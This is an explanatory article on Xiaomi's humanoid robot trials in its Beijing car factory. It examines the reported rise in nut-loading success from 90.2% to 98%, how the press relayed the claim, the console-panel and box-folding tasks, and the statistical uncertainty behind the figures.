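# Xiaomi's humanoid robots in its car factory and the 98% success rate

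## What did Xiaomi report in July 2026?

On 14 July 2026 Xiaomi announced that the humanoid robots it was trying out in its car plant had reached a 98% success rate at one job, loading nuts at an assembly station, up from 90.2% in March. The success rate is how often the robots do the job correctly. Xiaomi is a Chinese electronics company, best known for its smartphones, that began selling electric cars in 2024. It builds the cars at its own plant in Yizhuang, in south-east Beijing, and also develops humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and are built to work in places designed for people.

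A station is a fixed place on or beside a production line where people or machines carry out one set of operations before the car or part moves on. The cycle time is how long a station has to work on each car or part. At the fastest pace of Xiaomi's line it is 76 seconds, and the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office (2025) describes a new car leaving the line every 76 seconds. The plant has more than 700 industrial robots in its body shop alone. Each car passes through a long series of stations, and a station that overruns holds up the ones behind it. No machine builds a whole car in 76 seconds. Some headlines in July muddled this point, and Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, corrected them for Spanish readers by explaining that the humanoid has to keep up with one station on a line that other machines largely run.

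The nuts are self-tapping, so they cut their own thread as a machine tightens them. The robot picks them from an automatic feeder and sets them in a fixture, and the station then tightens them, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), which summarised Xiaomi's own account of the March trial. "Loading" therefore describes the robot's part better than "installing", the word many reports use.

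### The announcement of 14 July

Xiaomi released the news in a social media post by Lei Jun, its founder, chairman and chief executive, and in an official company statement. The technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng (凤凰网科技) reported both that afternoon in *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026).

Lei wrote that the robots had completed four months of "internship" in the car factory. Their success rate at loading nuts on both sides of the nut station had risen from 90.2% to 98%. The rate was 90% for each of two newer jobs in the final assembly shop: handling the side panels of the centre console, and folding the boxes that carry parts around the plant. He added that the robots had for the first time worked for a long stretch on parts that bend or change shape when handled, such as the console panels.

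Xiaomi's statement put the 98% one percentage point below the "human qualification rate". The Chinese term, 合格率, means a pass rate, here the share of the same operations that human workers complete to standard. Xiaomi gave the gap, which implies a human rate of 99%. That figure appears in, for example, *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」，柔性工件长时作业成功率逼近人工水平* (钟, 2026).

The 98% success rate applies only to the nut station. About one in ten attempts at the other two jobs still failed, and Xiaomi gave no human success rate for either. The uncut video that Lei posted shows the robot sorting console panels, one of the 90% jobs. It runs for 15 minutes, according to *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026), a fuller and rather promotional account on the Chinese technology site IT168. In March, Xiaomi had also mentioned a pilot at a station that fits the logo to the front of the car, but the July figures don't include that job.

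According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*, the published figures also leave out the robot model, the cycle time, the uptime, the level of autonomy and the number of parts handled. The 76-second cycle time that many articles print beside the 98% comes from the March trial, where it accompanied the 90.2% figure. Xiaomi may well have held the robots to the same pace in July, but the published figures do not establish it.

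### How the claim reached the English-language press

The article by 辛 went online at 15:35 on 14 July. A wire item that evening, 钛媒体's *小米披露机器人进厂新进展*, has nearly the same sentences in nearly the same order, which suggests that both writers worked from text Xiaomi had supplied. Jiemian, a Chinese business news site, also ran the story, and TechNode, an English-language site covering Chinese technology, then published a two-paragraph version that credited Jiemian.

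Much of the foreign coverage derives from those two paragraphs. Humanoid.guide cites TechNode, which cites Jiemian, and Parolari links to TechNode. The trade-press report *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* (Christa) ties the figure to a single assembly station and attributes it to Xiaomi. None of these outlets reports a count of its own, so the coverage adds no evidence beyond Xiaomi's own claim about the robots in its factory.

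Some coverage changed the wording. TechNode dropped "two-sided", so readers could not tell which operation the percentage described. Its headline attached the 98% to "some tasks", although only one task had reached that level. Some of this imprecision was already in the Chinese coverage, where 钛媒体's headline referred to "some scenarios". Parolari, otherwise careful, described the human benchmark as a standard for experienced workers, but the Chinese accounts refer only to human work.

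The reports differ more over what was a "first". According to 凤凰网科技, Lei's post said the robots had worked on flexible parts for a long duration for the first time, and it didn't mention anyone else's robots. 钟 takes this as a first for Xiaomi. TechNode reported it as the first time any humanoid robot had done such work in a car factory. The sentence in 钛媒体's item can be read either way, so TechNode did not invent its reading. But the narrower reading is safer, because establishing a world first would require a survey of what every other manufacturer had done, and no account of the announcement includes one.

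Accounts of the trial's length differ slightly. Lei wrote of four months, while the company's statement credited the improvement to "a quarter" of effort. The July announcement came a little over four months after the March one.

### The robots and the trials before July

Xiaomi's first humanoid, CyberOne, appeared in August 2022 with 21 degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move, so an elbow that only bends has one, and a wrist that tilts up and down and from side to side has two. Twenty-one is enough for the legs, arms and a few other joints, but it leaves few for the fingers, which matter a great deal in assembly work. A dexterous hand has several jointed fingers that the robot can move separately, while a gripper opens and closes like a pair of tongs. A dexterous hand can need a dozen or more degrees of freedom by itself. In his July post, Lei said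 his team was still exploring, among other things, a hand modelled on the human one and robots that work in coordination.

Xiaomi set up the robot programme in 2021, before CyberOne's debut, and began validating robots on the line at Yizhuang in 2025, according to 钟 (2026), in *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频*. The "four months" count only from the first public report, which Lei made on 2 March 2026 in an article on his WeChat account, as Zhang and Xing (2026) recount in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*. He said that the robots had begun autonomously working at the nut station and moving material boxes. They ran on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the company's vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

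The 90.2% baseline dates from the same days. Robotics and Automation News reports that two robots worked at the nut station for three hours without a break. The percentage refers to simultaneous loading on both sides, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). The March and July figures therefore describe the same operation, which is the minimum needed to compare them.

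On 19 August, five weeks after the July announcement, Xiaomi showed a new humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, where it picked up bouquets and handed them to visitors. Xiaomi said a large AI model, not a preset script, controlled the robot's movements, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026).

The new robot probably did some of the work behind Xiaomi's July figures, but Xiaomi has not confirmed this and did not name a model when it reported them. eWeek treats it as the machine that loaded the nuts, and says it was unveiled after roughly four months of training in the car factory. A factory video that Lei shared on 29 July shows one white robot and one black one, according to 钟, while the robot at the conference had a light-grey body and a matte-silver head. The colours prove little about whether they are the same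 model. The first factory footage with a model name attached dates from November, when two robots completed an eight-hour shift. *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (Long Văn, 2026) identifies them as CyberOne 02, citing two Chinese news outlets, The Paper and 21 Jingji. The models used in March and July remain unconfirmed, so the 90.2% and the 98% may have come from different hardware.

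### Why "interns"?

Lei had already called the robots interns on 2 March, and Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, explained the comparison that week to CNBC at the Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona. The robots on the line "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns", he said, in remarks quoted in TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). Lu was lowering expectations, though the robots did real work at a station and, by his account, kept up with the line, which he called the biggest challenge. The article adds that interns work under supervision and that someone steps in when they make a mistake.

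Xiaomi's July statement described the nut-loading robots as 1% short of 转正, the Chinese term for a trainee or probationer joining the regular staff. The company's engineers had made a similar comparison in the spring, writing in Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line* that the robot must develop from an "apprentice" into a "full-time worker".

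The image makes the remaining distance look shorter than Lei's own remarks imply. The gap of one percentage point is only in the pass rate. In March, Lei said his team was also tracking mean time between failures, the average running time from one breakdown to the next. He said it was improving but gave no number. He also set a much harder test. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures on the way to one success, but a factory needs "10,000 consecutive successes". He conceded that the robots might still look "clumsy".

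Lei nevertheless expects "large numbers" of humanoids to start work in Xiaomi's factories within five years, by early 2031. TechNode reported this as a plan to deploy them across the company's production facilities. Lei gave no number of robots, list of jobs or intermediate dates, so it will be hard to tell in 2031 whether Xiaomi has carried out the plan.

Lu said in March that the model in the trial was not for sale and that it was "too early to say" how large the market would become. In August, eWeek, citing the Chinese business site 36Kr, reported that the robotics unit had no outside revenue and was still working on prototypes and internal validation. Lu did not expect mass commercialisation soon. Without customers, the robotics work depends on Xiaomi's research budget, which was 33.1 billion yuan for the whole company in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics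 Progress* (2026).

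## What jobs does the robot do, and what makes them hard?

The robot puts nuts where a machine can tighten them, fills a rack with panels for the assembly line, and folds up empty boxes. None of these three jobs involves fastening anything to a car. The nut station is in the die-casting workshop. The other two jobs are in the logistics area of the final assembly shop, according to Xiaomi's July statement, so the robot there works beside the assembly line rather than on it.

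People find this sort of handling easy. For a robot, the difficulty is usually in the last few centimetres, where the part it is holding meets another object and a small error in position can cause a collision.

### Loading nuts

The nuts at Xiaomi's station go on die-cast floor parts, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*. In die casting, a machine forces molten metal into a steel mould. Carmakers use very large castings to replace dozens of smaller pieces they would otherwise weld together.

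The usual self-tapping nut for soft metals such as aluminium is a short sleeve with a cutting thread on the outside. It stays in the casting, and a bolt can later screw into it. Xiaomi's nut is probably this kind, since it goes on a bare casting and has ridges on the inside that a tool could grip.

The robot takes a nut from the feeder, carries it to the fixture and sets it on a locating pin, a small peg that holds the nut in an exact position. Slide conveyors and automatic positioning equipment then handle the tightening. Some reports attribute the tightening to the robot. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), for example, describes it tightening nuts for three hours. That would be a different job, because the robot would have to control the turning force as well as the position.

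Xiaomi named several things that spoil a placement. The first is the nut's spline, a set of ridges along the wall of its hole. A part with a smooth round hole drops onto a pin at any angle, but a splined part may go on only when its ridges meet matching gaps. Otherwise it stops at the top of the pin and looks almost right.

The nut also sits differently in the robot's hand each time. ChinaEVHome attributes this to the spline, but ridges inside the nut should not affect how fingers grip the outside. The angle probably varies anyway, and the spline makes that variation matter. The site also shows stills from Xiaomi of successful placements. In some, the nut goes straight on. In others, the robot has to turn it, shift it sideways, bring it in at a slant or correct it a second time. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often each correction works, but they do show that replaying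 one recorded movement would not be enough.

The locating pin's magnetic pull also makes the nut harder to place. The magnet is presumably there to keep the nut in place once it is on. But the pull grows stronger as the nut gets closer, so a nut that is slightly off centre can jump against the pin and stick there at an angle, or slip in the robot's fingers just when the robot needs the finest control.

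Cameras help least at this moment because the hand may cover both the nut and the pin. Changes in the factory lighting also make the picture less reliable. Fingertip sensors can detect contact, but they also respond when a finger knocks against nearby equipment. Xiaomi therefore combines camera and touch data with measurements of the robot's own joints.

In the March trial, which produced the 90.2% figure, the two robots probably stood on opposite sides of the station. Xiaomi says they kept up with the line's fastest pace, which would be about 140 cycles in their three hours of work. It also calls the work autonomous, which means nobody steered the robots through the movements, but people may still have supervised them.

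Accounts of the trial don't say how many nuts the robot puts on pegs in each 76-second cycle, so nobody outside Xiaomi can work out how long it had for each one. Robotics and Automation News points out that it is also unclear which car the parts were for. Xiaomi named cycle time and yield, the share of work that comes out right, as the hurdles to wider use.

### Sorting console panels

"Sorting" is a slightly loose translation of 排序, which means putting things in order. Car plants usually call this work sequencing. A line that builds several versions of a car needs the right panel to arrive with each car, so someone has to load the parts into a rack in the order the line will use them. At Xiaomi's station, the robot takes a specified panel out of a box and puts it in a specified slot of a wheeled rack on the opposite side.

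The panels cover the sides of the centre console, between the front seats. 凤凰网科技 describes them as long, narrow pieces of soft black plastic. Lei Jun said in his July post that the hardest thing about putting robots in a factory was getting them to work stably for long periods on large, irregular and flexible parts.

The box holds three rows of panels, and the far row is the first problem. To reach it, the robot has to lean over the box, and it could tip over if its centre of mass moves beyond the area its feet cover. It puts one hand on the edge of the box, which gives it another point of support, and reaches with the other. 辛 gives this as an example of how closely the robot's movements resemble those of a skilled worker.

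The robot has one hand on the box, so it must pick up the panel with the other, gripping it wherever it can reach. That grip is rarely the best one for placing the panel, so the robot then uses both hands to change its hold. It also makes small adjustments to the panel's angle in its hand, guided by the sensed positions of the hand's joints.

These adjustments matter because the panel is long. Xiaomi has published no dimensions, but if it were 60 centimetres long, an error of one degree at one end would move the other end by about a centimetre. The same error in a nut two centimetres across would move its edge by about a third of a millimetre.

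The task is harder because the panel is soft. It bends under its own weight and swings when the robot turns towards the rack, so the position of the hand doesn't reliably show where the far end is, as it would with a rigid part. The slot is narrow, and a panel that enters it crooked will catch on the edge.

Xiaomi handles caught panels with what it calls active compliance. In engineering, compliance is how far something gives when a force acts on it. A conventional industrial arm is stiff, so if something blocks its programmed path, it pushes harder until the part bends or the controller stops the arm. Rubber pads or springs would make the arm give a little, but always in the same fixed way. With active compliance, sensors measure the force and the controller changes the movement in response. The arm can then yield sideways, where the panel is rubbing against the slot, while still pushing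 forwards.

Xiaomi's robot measures force at the end of its arm. According to 辛, when a panel hooks or jams, the robot shifts its posture slightly and tries again, several times if necessary, instead of repeating the programmed movement. In November, 凤凰网科技 published the fullest description, an account of a later run at the same station. The robot changed the angle of its wrist, drew the stuck panel back a little, lined it up again and pushed it in.

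That account contrasts the robot with traditional automation, in which one jammed panel would stop the machine until a person reset it. The contrast is fair for an arm that only follows a path. But engineers have used force control to fit parts together with ordinary industrial arms for decades, so a robot doesn't need a human shape to recover from a jam. Retries also take time, and Xiaomi published no cycle time for the panel station in July.

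The July evidence for this job is Lei's 15-minute video, which is somewhat useful because it is uncut, whereas an edited clip can leave out failures. At a 90% success rate, the video should show some failures unless the robot handled very few panels. Neither 辛 nor 凤凰网科技, which also covered the video in July, reports how many panels the robot handled or how many times it failed.

TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) describes "long-duration continuous operations" on flexible parts, and Xiaomi's own wording is similar. The only duration in the July accounts of this job is the video's fifteen minutes, compared with the three hours the robots had spent at the nut station in March. Xiaomi may have run the panel station for much longer off camera, but it did not report a full eight-hour run there until November, as 凤凰网科技 noted at the time.

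### Folding boxes

Many parts reach a car plant in plastic boxes whose sides fold flat, so that the empties take up less room. Someone has to fold them and send them back. TechNode calls the job "folding and recycling", but the Chinese word, 回收, here means collecting the boxes for reuse. Xiaomi had already been trying its robots at a station for handling such boxes in March, and the July job may have grown out of that pilot. (Robotics and Automation News listed it as a "toilet bin" station, almost certainly a slip for "tote bin".)

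One robot sets a box down in front of another, which folds it. To release a side, the folding robot has to get a fingertip behind a pull ring and prise it open. Xiaomi singles out this movement as delicate because the robot must sense the contact and control its fingertip exactly. The finger slides off the ring if it is too shallow and jams against the box if it is too deep.

Both arms then fold the box together, and Xiaomi regards this coordination as the key to keeping up a fast pace. Before folding the second side, the robot has to turn the whole box so that the latch faces it. A worker could probably avoid this extra movement by reaching across and releasing the far latch by feel. The robot cannot do that yet, but the team plans to have it try once it has a better hand.

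The folded boxes go into a stack, and a robot pushes the stack to its destination. The robots have to keep the same pace. Otherwise, boxes will pile up in front of the second one or it will run out of boxes to fold. Xiaomi says it has solved this problem and the station runs stably. That description is generous, because the job failed one time in ten.

Xiaomi keeps a remote link so that a person can take over the robot when a failure is dangerous or irreversible. The company gives no examples, but a toppling stack would be an obvious one, because the robot may have no practised way to rebuild a stack that has spread across the floor, whereas it can pull out a jammed panel and try again. In its July statement, Xiaomi does not mention whether or how often staff used the link.

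Lei's video of 29 July shows part of this work. The white robot folds a box and pushes it to one side. The camera then turns to show the black robot, which has been filming and makes a victory sign. The clip is mostly a joke, and folding one box doesn't show that the robot is reliable, though 钟 presents it as a sign of real progress with robots on the line.

### Sight, touch, strength and balance

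The nut job relies most on the fingertips. The final movement is tiny and the hand may hide it from the cameras, so the robot depends on touch to tell whether the nut has seated or is resting on top of the pin. Pulling the ring on the box also depends on touch, but there the finger has to apply force as well as find the right position.

Sight matters more in the panel job, because the robot has to find one panel in a deep box, judge how it is bending, and bring its far end to a slot well away from the hand. Touch starts to matter late in the job, when the panel meets the rack.

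None of the work seems to need much strength, although the accounts give no weights. Nuts are light, and the plastic panels are more awkward than heavy. Pushing a stack of boxes probably takes the most force, and it also makes balancing harder because the stack pushes back. Leaning into the panel box makes balancing harder still. Balancing is easier at the nut station, where 辛 describes the robots as working rooted to the spot.

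The nut station's higher success rate does not show that its job is the easiest. Xiaomi had been working on that station since at least March, while the July figures for the other two jobs were the first it had published. The nut station's first published success rate was also about 90%.

### What the factory arranges in advance

The robot has a good deal of help at every station. The feeder presents the nuts and the fixture provides a definite place to put them, so the robot only has to move them a short distance. At the panel station, the factory's computer system sends the robot the panel's identity and slot number, which a human worker might get from a paper list. The robot doesn't have to read anything or work out the order, but it still has to find the panel and get it into the slot. At the box station, the robots exchange their working status through the same system, so neither has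 to judge from the other's movements when to begin.

By November, automated carts were bringing the boxes of panels to the station, and the robot started when a cart arrived, according to 凤凰网科技. The software that schedules the robots was also connected to the workshop's production management system.

These arrangements are sensible, and factories make similar ones for human workers, but they make the three jobs weaker evidence of general ability. 辛 takes the spread from one station to three as proof that the robot's skills carry over from job to job. Some skills may, such as grasping and keeping balance. But the article gives no figure for the new training or engineering each station needed, so it is hard to tell which skills transferred and which Xiaomi built afresh.

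How the panels are packed could also make a large difference. Panels that each stand in their own divider are easy to locate with cameras, but loose panels that have slid over one another in transit are a much harder problem. Xiaomi mentions the three rows but doesn't say how the panels lie within them.

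## What does the 98% figure measure, and how certain is it?

The 98% is the share of two-sided nut-loading operations that the robots completed correctly, by Xiaomi's count. Xiaomi did not publish the number of operations or its rules for counting them. The rise from 90.2% is probably real, because chance would rarely produce so large a difference, even in tests lasting only a few hours. The one-point gap between the robots and human workers is much less certain, because it could be due entirely to chance or to a difference in how Xiaomi scored robots and people.

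### What Xiaomi left out

A 98% success rate could easily be luck if it came from 50 attempts, but not if it came from 10,000. Christa noted in the trade press that it was unclear how many cycles the evaluation covered, what counted as an error, and whether Xiaomi took into account rework (fixing a faulty part afterwards) or human intervention (a person correcting, resetting or taking over from the robot). Christa also found no independent review of the figure.

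Xiaomi also hasn't published the test period. In July, it wrote that the rate had reached 98% after a quarter of work. That could be an average over several weeks, the result of one shift, or the best run so far. The difference matters because a less reliable robot can reach 98% in a single run by chance. In three hours at 76 seconds a cycle, a robot completes about 142 cycles. If its true success rate is 95%, it will fail three times or fewer in roughly one run out of 14, and so score 98% or better. Over ten runs, it has about an even chance of doing so at least once. Nothing suggests that Xiaomi picked its figure this way, but the published information doesn't rule it out.

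Xiaomi also did not confirm that the 76-second limit still applied. A time limit is part of the definition of success, because a robot that may keep trying will succeed more often. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports an example. Robot arms turned a mug the right way up more often in the real world than in simulation, although the team had expected the opposite. A person decided when to end each real trial, while a timer ended the simulated ones. When the team cut the real trials off at the simulator's limit, the real-world success rate was about as low as the simulated one. If Xiaomi's robots had 90 seconds per cycle in July, the 98% would be for an easier job than the 90.2% was.

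### What counts as a success?

The robot's part of the job ends when the nut is on the locating pin, but Xiaomi has not explained who or what decides whether it is on properly. A camera or a person could judge the placement immediately, or the tightening equipment could reveal a bad placement a few seconds later, which would be a stricter check.

People can disagree about whether a robot succeeded, even at a simple task they watched together. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated over the table and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success.

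Retries could make a bigger difference, and the robots make them at both the nut and panel stations. Suppose a robot gets the nut on at the first attempt 86% of the time and has the same chance on one retry. Both attempts would fail about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14), so the final success rate would be about 98%.

The rule for counting successes also has to stay the same between tests. If Xiaomi had counted only first attempts in March and allowed one retry in July, the rate could have gone from 90.2% to 99% without any improvement in the robot. The two announcements describe the operation the same way and give no reason to suspect such a change. A nut that goes on at the second attempt may also be good enough for the factory, as long as the robot finishes in time.

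It is also unclear how Xiaomi counted cycles in which a person helped. In 1,000 cycles, for example, the robots might finish 960 alone, fail in 20 and need help in another 20. The success rate would be 98% if Xiaomi counted the helped cycles as successes, about 98% if it left them out (960 of 980), and 96% if it counted them as failures. Xiaomi called the March run autonomous, but no account of the July figure includes a count of interventions. Xiaomi mentioned a remote takeover link in the box-folding passage of its July statement, so it is unclear whether the nut station has one.

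Reports of the eight-hour trial in November give more detail on this point, although they concern the panel station. According to 凤凰网科技, safety staff stood by throughout and never had to step in. When a part fell, a small wheeled robot stopped its work to clear it up. Xiaomi might count that as a failure by the first robot or as a success for the group. Xiaomi said in its November announcement that the robots met the station's needs for a full day, but neither account gives a success rate. The video of the shift runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, which makes it hard for outsiders to count the failures.

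### One side or two?

In the March coverage, Internet Info Agency (2026) described "bilateral installation" by two robots, while TechRepublic reported that the robots completed about 90% of their assigned tasks, which leaves open what counted as one task. The most natural reading is that a cycle counts as a success only if the nuts on both sides are installed correctly. Parolari mentions two positioning points, which would fit one nut on each side.

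On that reading, if the two sides fail independently and equally often, the combined success rate is the square of each side's rate. The square root of 0.98 is 0.990, so each side would succeed about 99% of the time. The same calculation gives 95% per side in March, so failures on each side would have fallen from about one in 20 to one in 100.

The two sides may not fail independently, because a change in the lighting or a poor batch of nuts could cause both to fail at once. If they always failed together, the success rate for each side would be 98%, the same as the combined rate. The true rate per side should lie between 98% and 99%.

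This matters most for the comparison with people, because Xiaomi has not said whether the human rate uses the same unit. If the human 99% counts each side separately and the robots' 98% counts pairs, people would get both sides right 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the time, and the robots would already match them. If instead the robots' 98% counts single sides and the human 99% counts pairs, the robots' rate for pairs would be about 96%, three points below the human rate.

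The human figure is also a pass rate, which in a factory usually means the share of parts that pass inspection, after workers have had a chance to correct mistakes. A worker who drops a nut picks up another, and probably nobody records a failure. If Xiaomi counts every nut a robot drops as a failure, it is judging the robots by a stricter standard than the workers.

The 99% figure for humans has even weaker support than the robots' 98%. On the page by 钟, it appears only in an AI-generated summary above the article. None of the accounts includes the number of workers or operations Xiaomi measured. Xiaomi also gave the March rate to a tenth of a percentage point but the July rate as a whole number. If both 98% and 99% are rounded, the real gap could be anything from almost zero to two percentage points.

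### What could a three-hour test show?

Xiaomi has not published a sample size, which is needed to calculate how far chance alone could have moved a success rate. The figures below are therefore illustrations. They assume that each percentage came from three hours of work, as the March one did, and that each 76-second cycle counted once, which again gives 142 cycles.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest textbook formula works badly near 100%, and here its upper limit would be slightly above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating robot training, gives the formula:

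$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In 142 cycles, the closest count to 98% is 139 successes, which gives an interval of 94.0% to 99.3%. The closest count to 90.2% is 128 successes, which gives an interval of 84.1% to 94.0%.

(Strictly, 142 cycles cannot produce the March figure, because 128 successes is 90.1% and 129 is 90.8%. A count of 129 out of 143 would fit, and "three hours" is probably a round number anyway. But 46 out of 51 would fit too, as would many larger counts.)

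On these assumptions, the improvement is fairly clear, even though the two intervals meet at about 94%. The TRI LBM Team warns that intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a difference between two results. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, compares the 14 failures with the 3 directly. If the robots had not improved, there would be about a 1% chance of a difference at least that large.

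A longer test would narrow the range considerably:

| Cycles | Time at 76 seconds each | 95% interval for an observed rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 hours | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 142 | 3.0 hours | 94.0% to 99.3% |
| 500 | 10.6 hours | 96.4% to 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 21.1 hours | 96.9% to 98.7% |
| 2,000 | 42.2 hours | 97.3% to 98.5% |

The same formula applies to the panel and box jobs, which both have a reported success rate of 90%. Nine successes in ten attempts would give an interval from 60% to 98%, while 90 in 100 would give 83% to 94%. Xiaomi surely made more than ten attempts at each job, but the true success rates of the two jobs could still differ by several points.

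All these calculations treat the cycles as independent, like coin tosses, but on a real line they probably are not. A feeder that slips out of position can cause a string of failures, and a good batch of nuts can cause a string of successes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, has the same problem because each job in a run starts from the state the previous one left. The paper warns that treating such jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and recommends either using whole runs as the unit of analysis or adjusting for the dependence within them.

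Counting each whole run as one observation would reduce Xiaomi's three hours in March to just one observation. A milder correction is to treat the sample as smaller. If the 142 cycles carried only as much information as 71 independent ones, the interval for 98% would widen to between 91% and 99.5%, and the improvement since March would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Counting each side separately would double the sample to 284, but the two sides share the same lighting, parts and interruptions, so it would provide much less than twice the information.

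The strength of the evidence for a real improvement therefore depends partly on how long Xiaomi tested. It probably collected far more than three hours of data over four months, which would make the rise much larger than chance could explain. Even then, the robots might have had an easier job in July.

### Can Xiaomi tell 98% from 99%?

The three-hour test doesn't show whether the robots are worse than people. The uncertainty interval for their success rate includes both 99%, which would match human workers, and 95%, which would put the robots well behind.

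The sample needed to separate two rates depends mainly on the distance between them. The standard formula for each group is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm in either direction at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which distinguishing rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per group, and the formula above gives the same number.

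Distinguishing a 98% success rate for the robots from a 99% rate for the workers would take about 2,300 cycles from each group. At 76 seconds a cycle, that is about 49 hours each, or just over six eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of testing for a laboratory but not for a car factory, so Xiaomi may well have enough data already. If so, publishing the two counts would remove most of this uncertainty.

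Scoring mistakes would remain. The TRI LBM Team had a second group of people recheck about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real-world trials. The success rates the two groups recorded differed by 2.31%, more than twice the gap between Xiaomi's robots and its workers. Scoring a nut on a pin should be easier than scoring the kitchen tasks in that study, especially with a sensor. But at a 98% success rate, a few wrong labels in every hundred could double the number of recorded failures or remove them.

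### How researchers test robots

Researchers who evaluate robots have been trying to fix the same weaknesses in their own field. They usually compare policies, the trained programs that control a robot, and call each attempt a trial or rollout. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They recommend defining success in detail before the test and having someone other than the policy's designer score the trials.

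Results from one laboratory show why the starting conditions matter. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions. After staff reorganised the laboratory, the unchanged policy failed all eight trials from the same positions. Xiaomi's two figures are four months apart, and a steadier feeder or better lighting could have raised the rate without any change in the robot.

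To avoid this problem, researchers can alternate between policies within a single session and hide from the scorer which one is running. The TRI LBM Team did this in 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. Before each trial, an operator matched the scene to a stored image so that every policy started from nearly the same arrangement. Even then, the team thought it might have missed small differences. It also warned that researchers may be measuring statistical noise in many robotics papers because they run too few trials.

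Xiaomi could run a similar test at the nut station by alternating the March and July software over a few shifts, with the same feeder and supply of nuts. For the human comparison, workers and robots could take turns. This would be easier to keep blind than most robot tests, because an inspector could check the placed nuts without knowing which had loaded them.

A record of how the robot failed would also be useful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored each step of a task in which two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it. One policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials (17%), but it flipped the pancake every time. Most of its failures came when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards, which the success rate alone would not show. At Xiaomi's station, the useful categories might be dropped nuts, crooked nuts, cycles that ran out of time and cycles that needed a person. These failures can have very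 different consequences on a production line.

A team that checks its results every day and stops testing as soon as they look good will tend to overstate its success, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this. Sequential tests do, because their rules account for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) covers comparing policies with early stopping. *Physical AI* describes one such test that uses 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other methods with the same statistical guarantees.

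*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures other than plain success or failure. Scoring partial progress can further reduce the number of trials needed because each trial yields more information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, reports that a sequential test on graded scores needed about 45% fewer trials. In one case, 18 trials established a gap that would have taken 80 using only success or failure. A graded score for installing a nut could include the time taken and the number of corrections the robot made.

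The same survey recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a single success rate. That gives a margin of error of ten points either way at worst, when the rate is near 50%. This is precise enough to compare experimental policies that fail often, but much too coarse to distinguish 98% from 99%.

Few research projects meet all these standards. RoboArena, a testing network spanning seven institutions, has run hundreds of double-blind comparisons of policies, but according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, it reports no confidence intervals and no trial counts for individual policies. AutoEval treats a variation of ten percentage points as natural and plots intervals without giving the formula for them. By comparison with these projects, Xiaomi's omissions are fairly ordinary for a company announcement. But Xiaomi's line can supply a new trial every 76 seconds, while most laboratories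 have to set up each one by hand.

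## Is 98% reliable enough for a production line?

A 98% success rate may be enough for a single station if someone nearby can quickly correct mistakes. It is too low for a station that has to run unattended, and a line with many such stations would stop far too often. The success rate alone is not enough to judge by, because how much a failure disrupts production depends on what happens in the next minute or two.

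### Failures per shift

An eight-hour shift allows about 379 cycles at the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per cycle. The table uses Xiaomi's rates as reported and counts each cycle as one attempt. The last row is for comparison.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robots, March) | 37 | 13 minutes | Practically zero |
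| 98% (robots, July) | 8 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.05% |
| 99% (human workers) | 4 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 21 hours | 68% |

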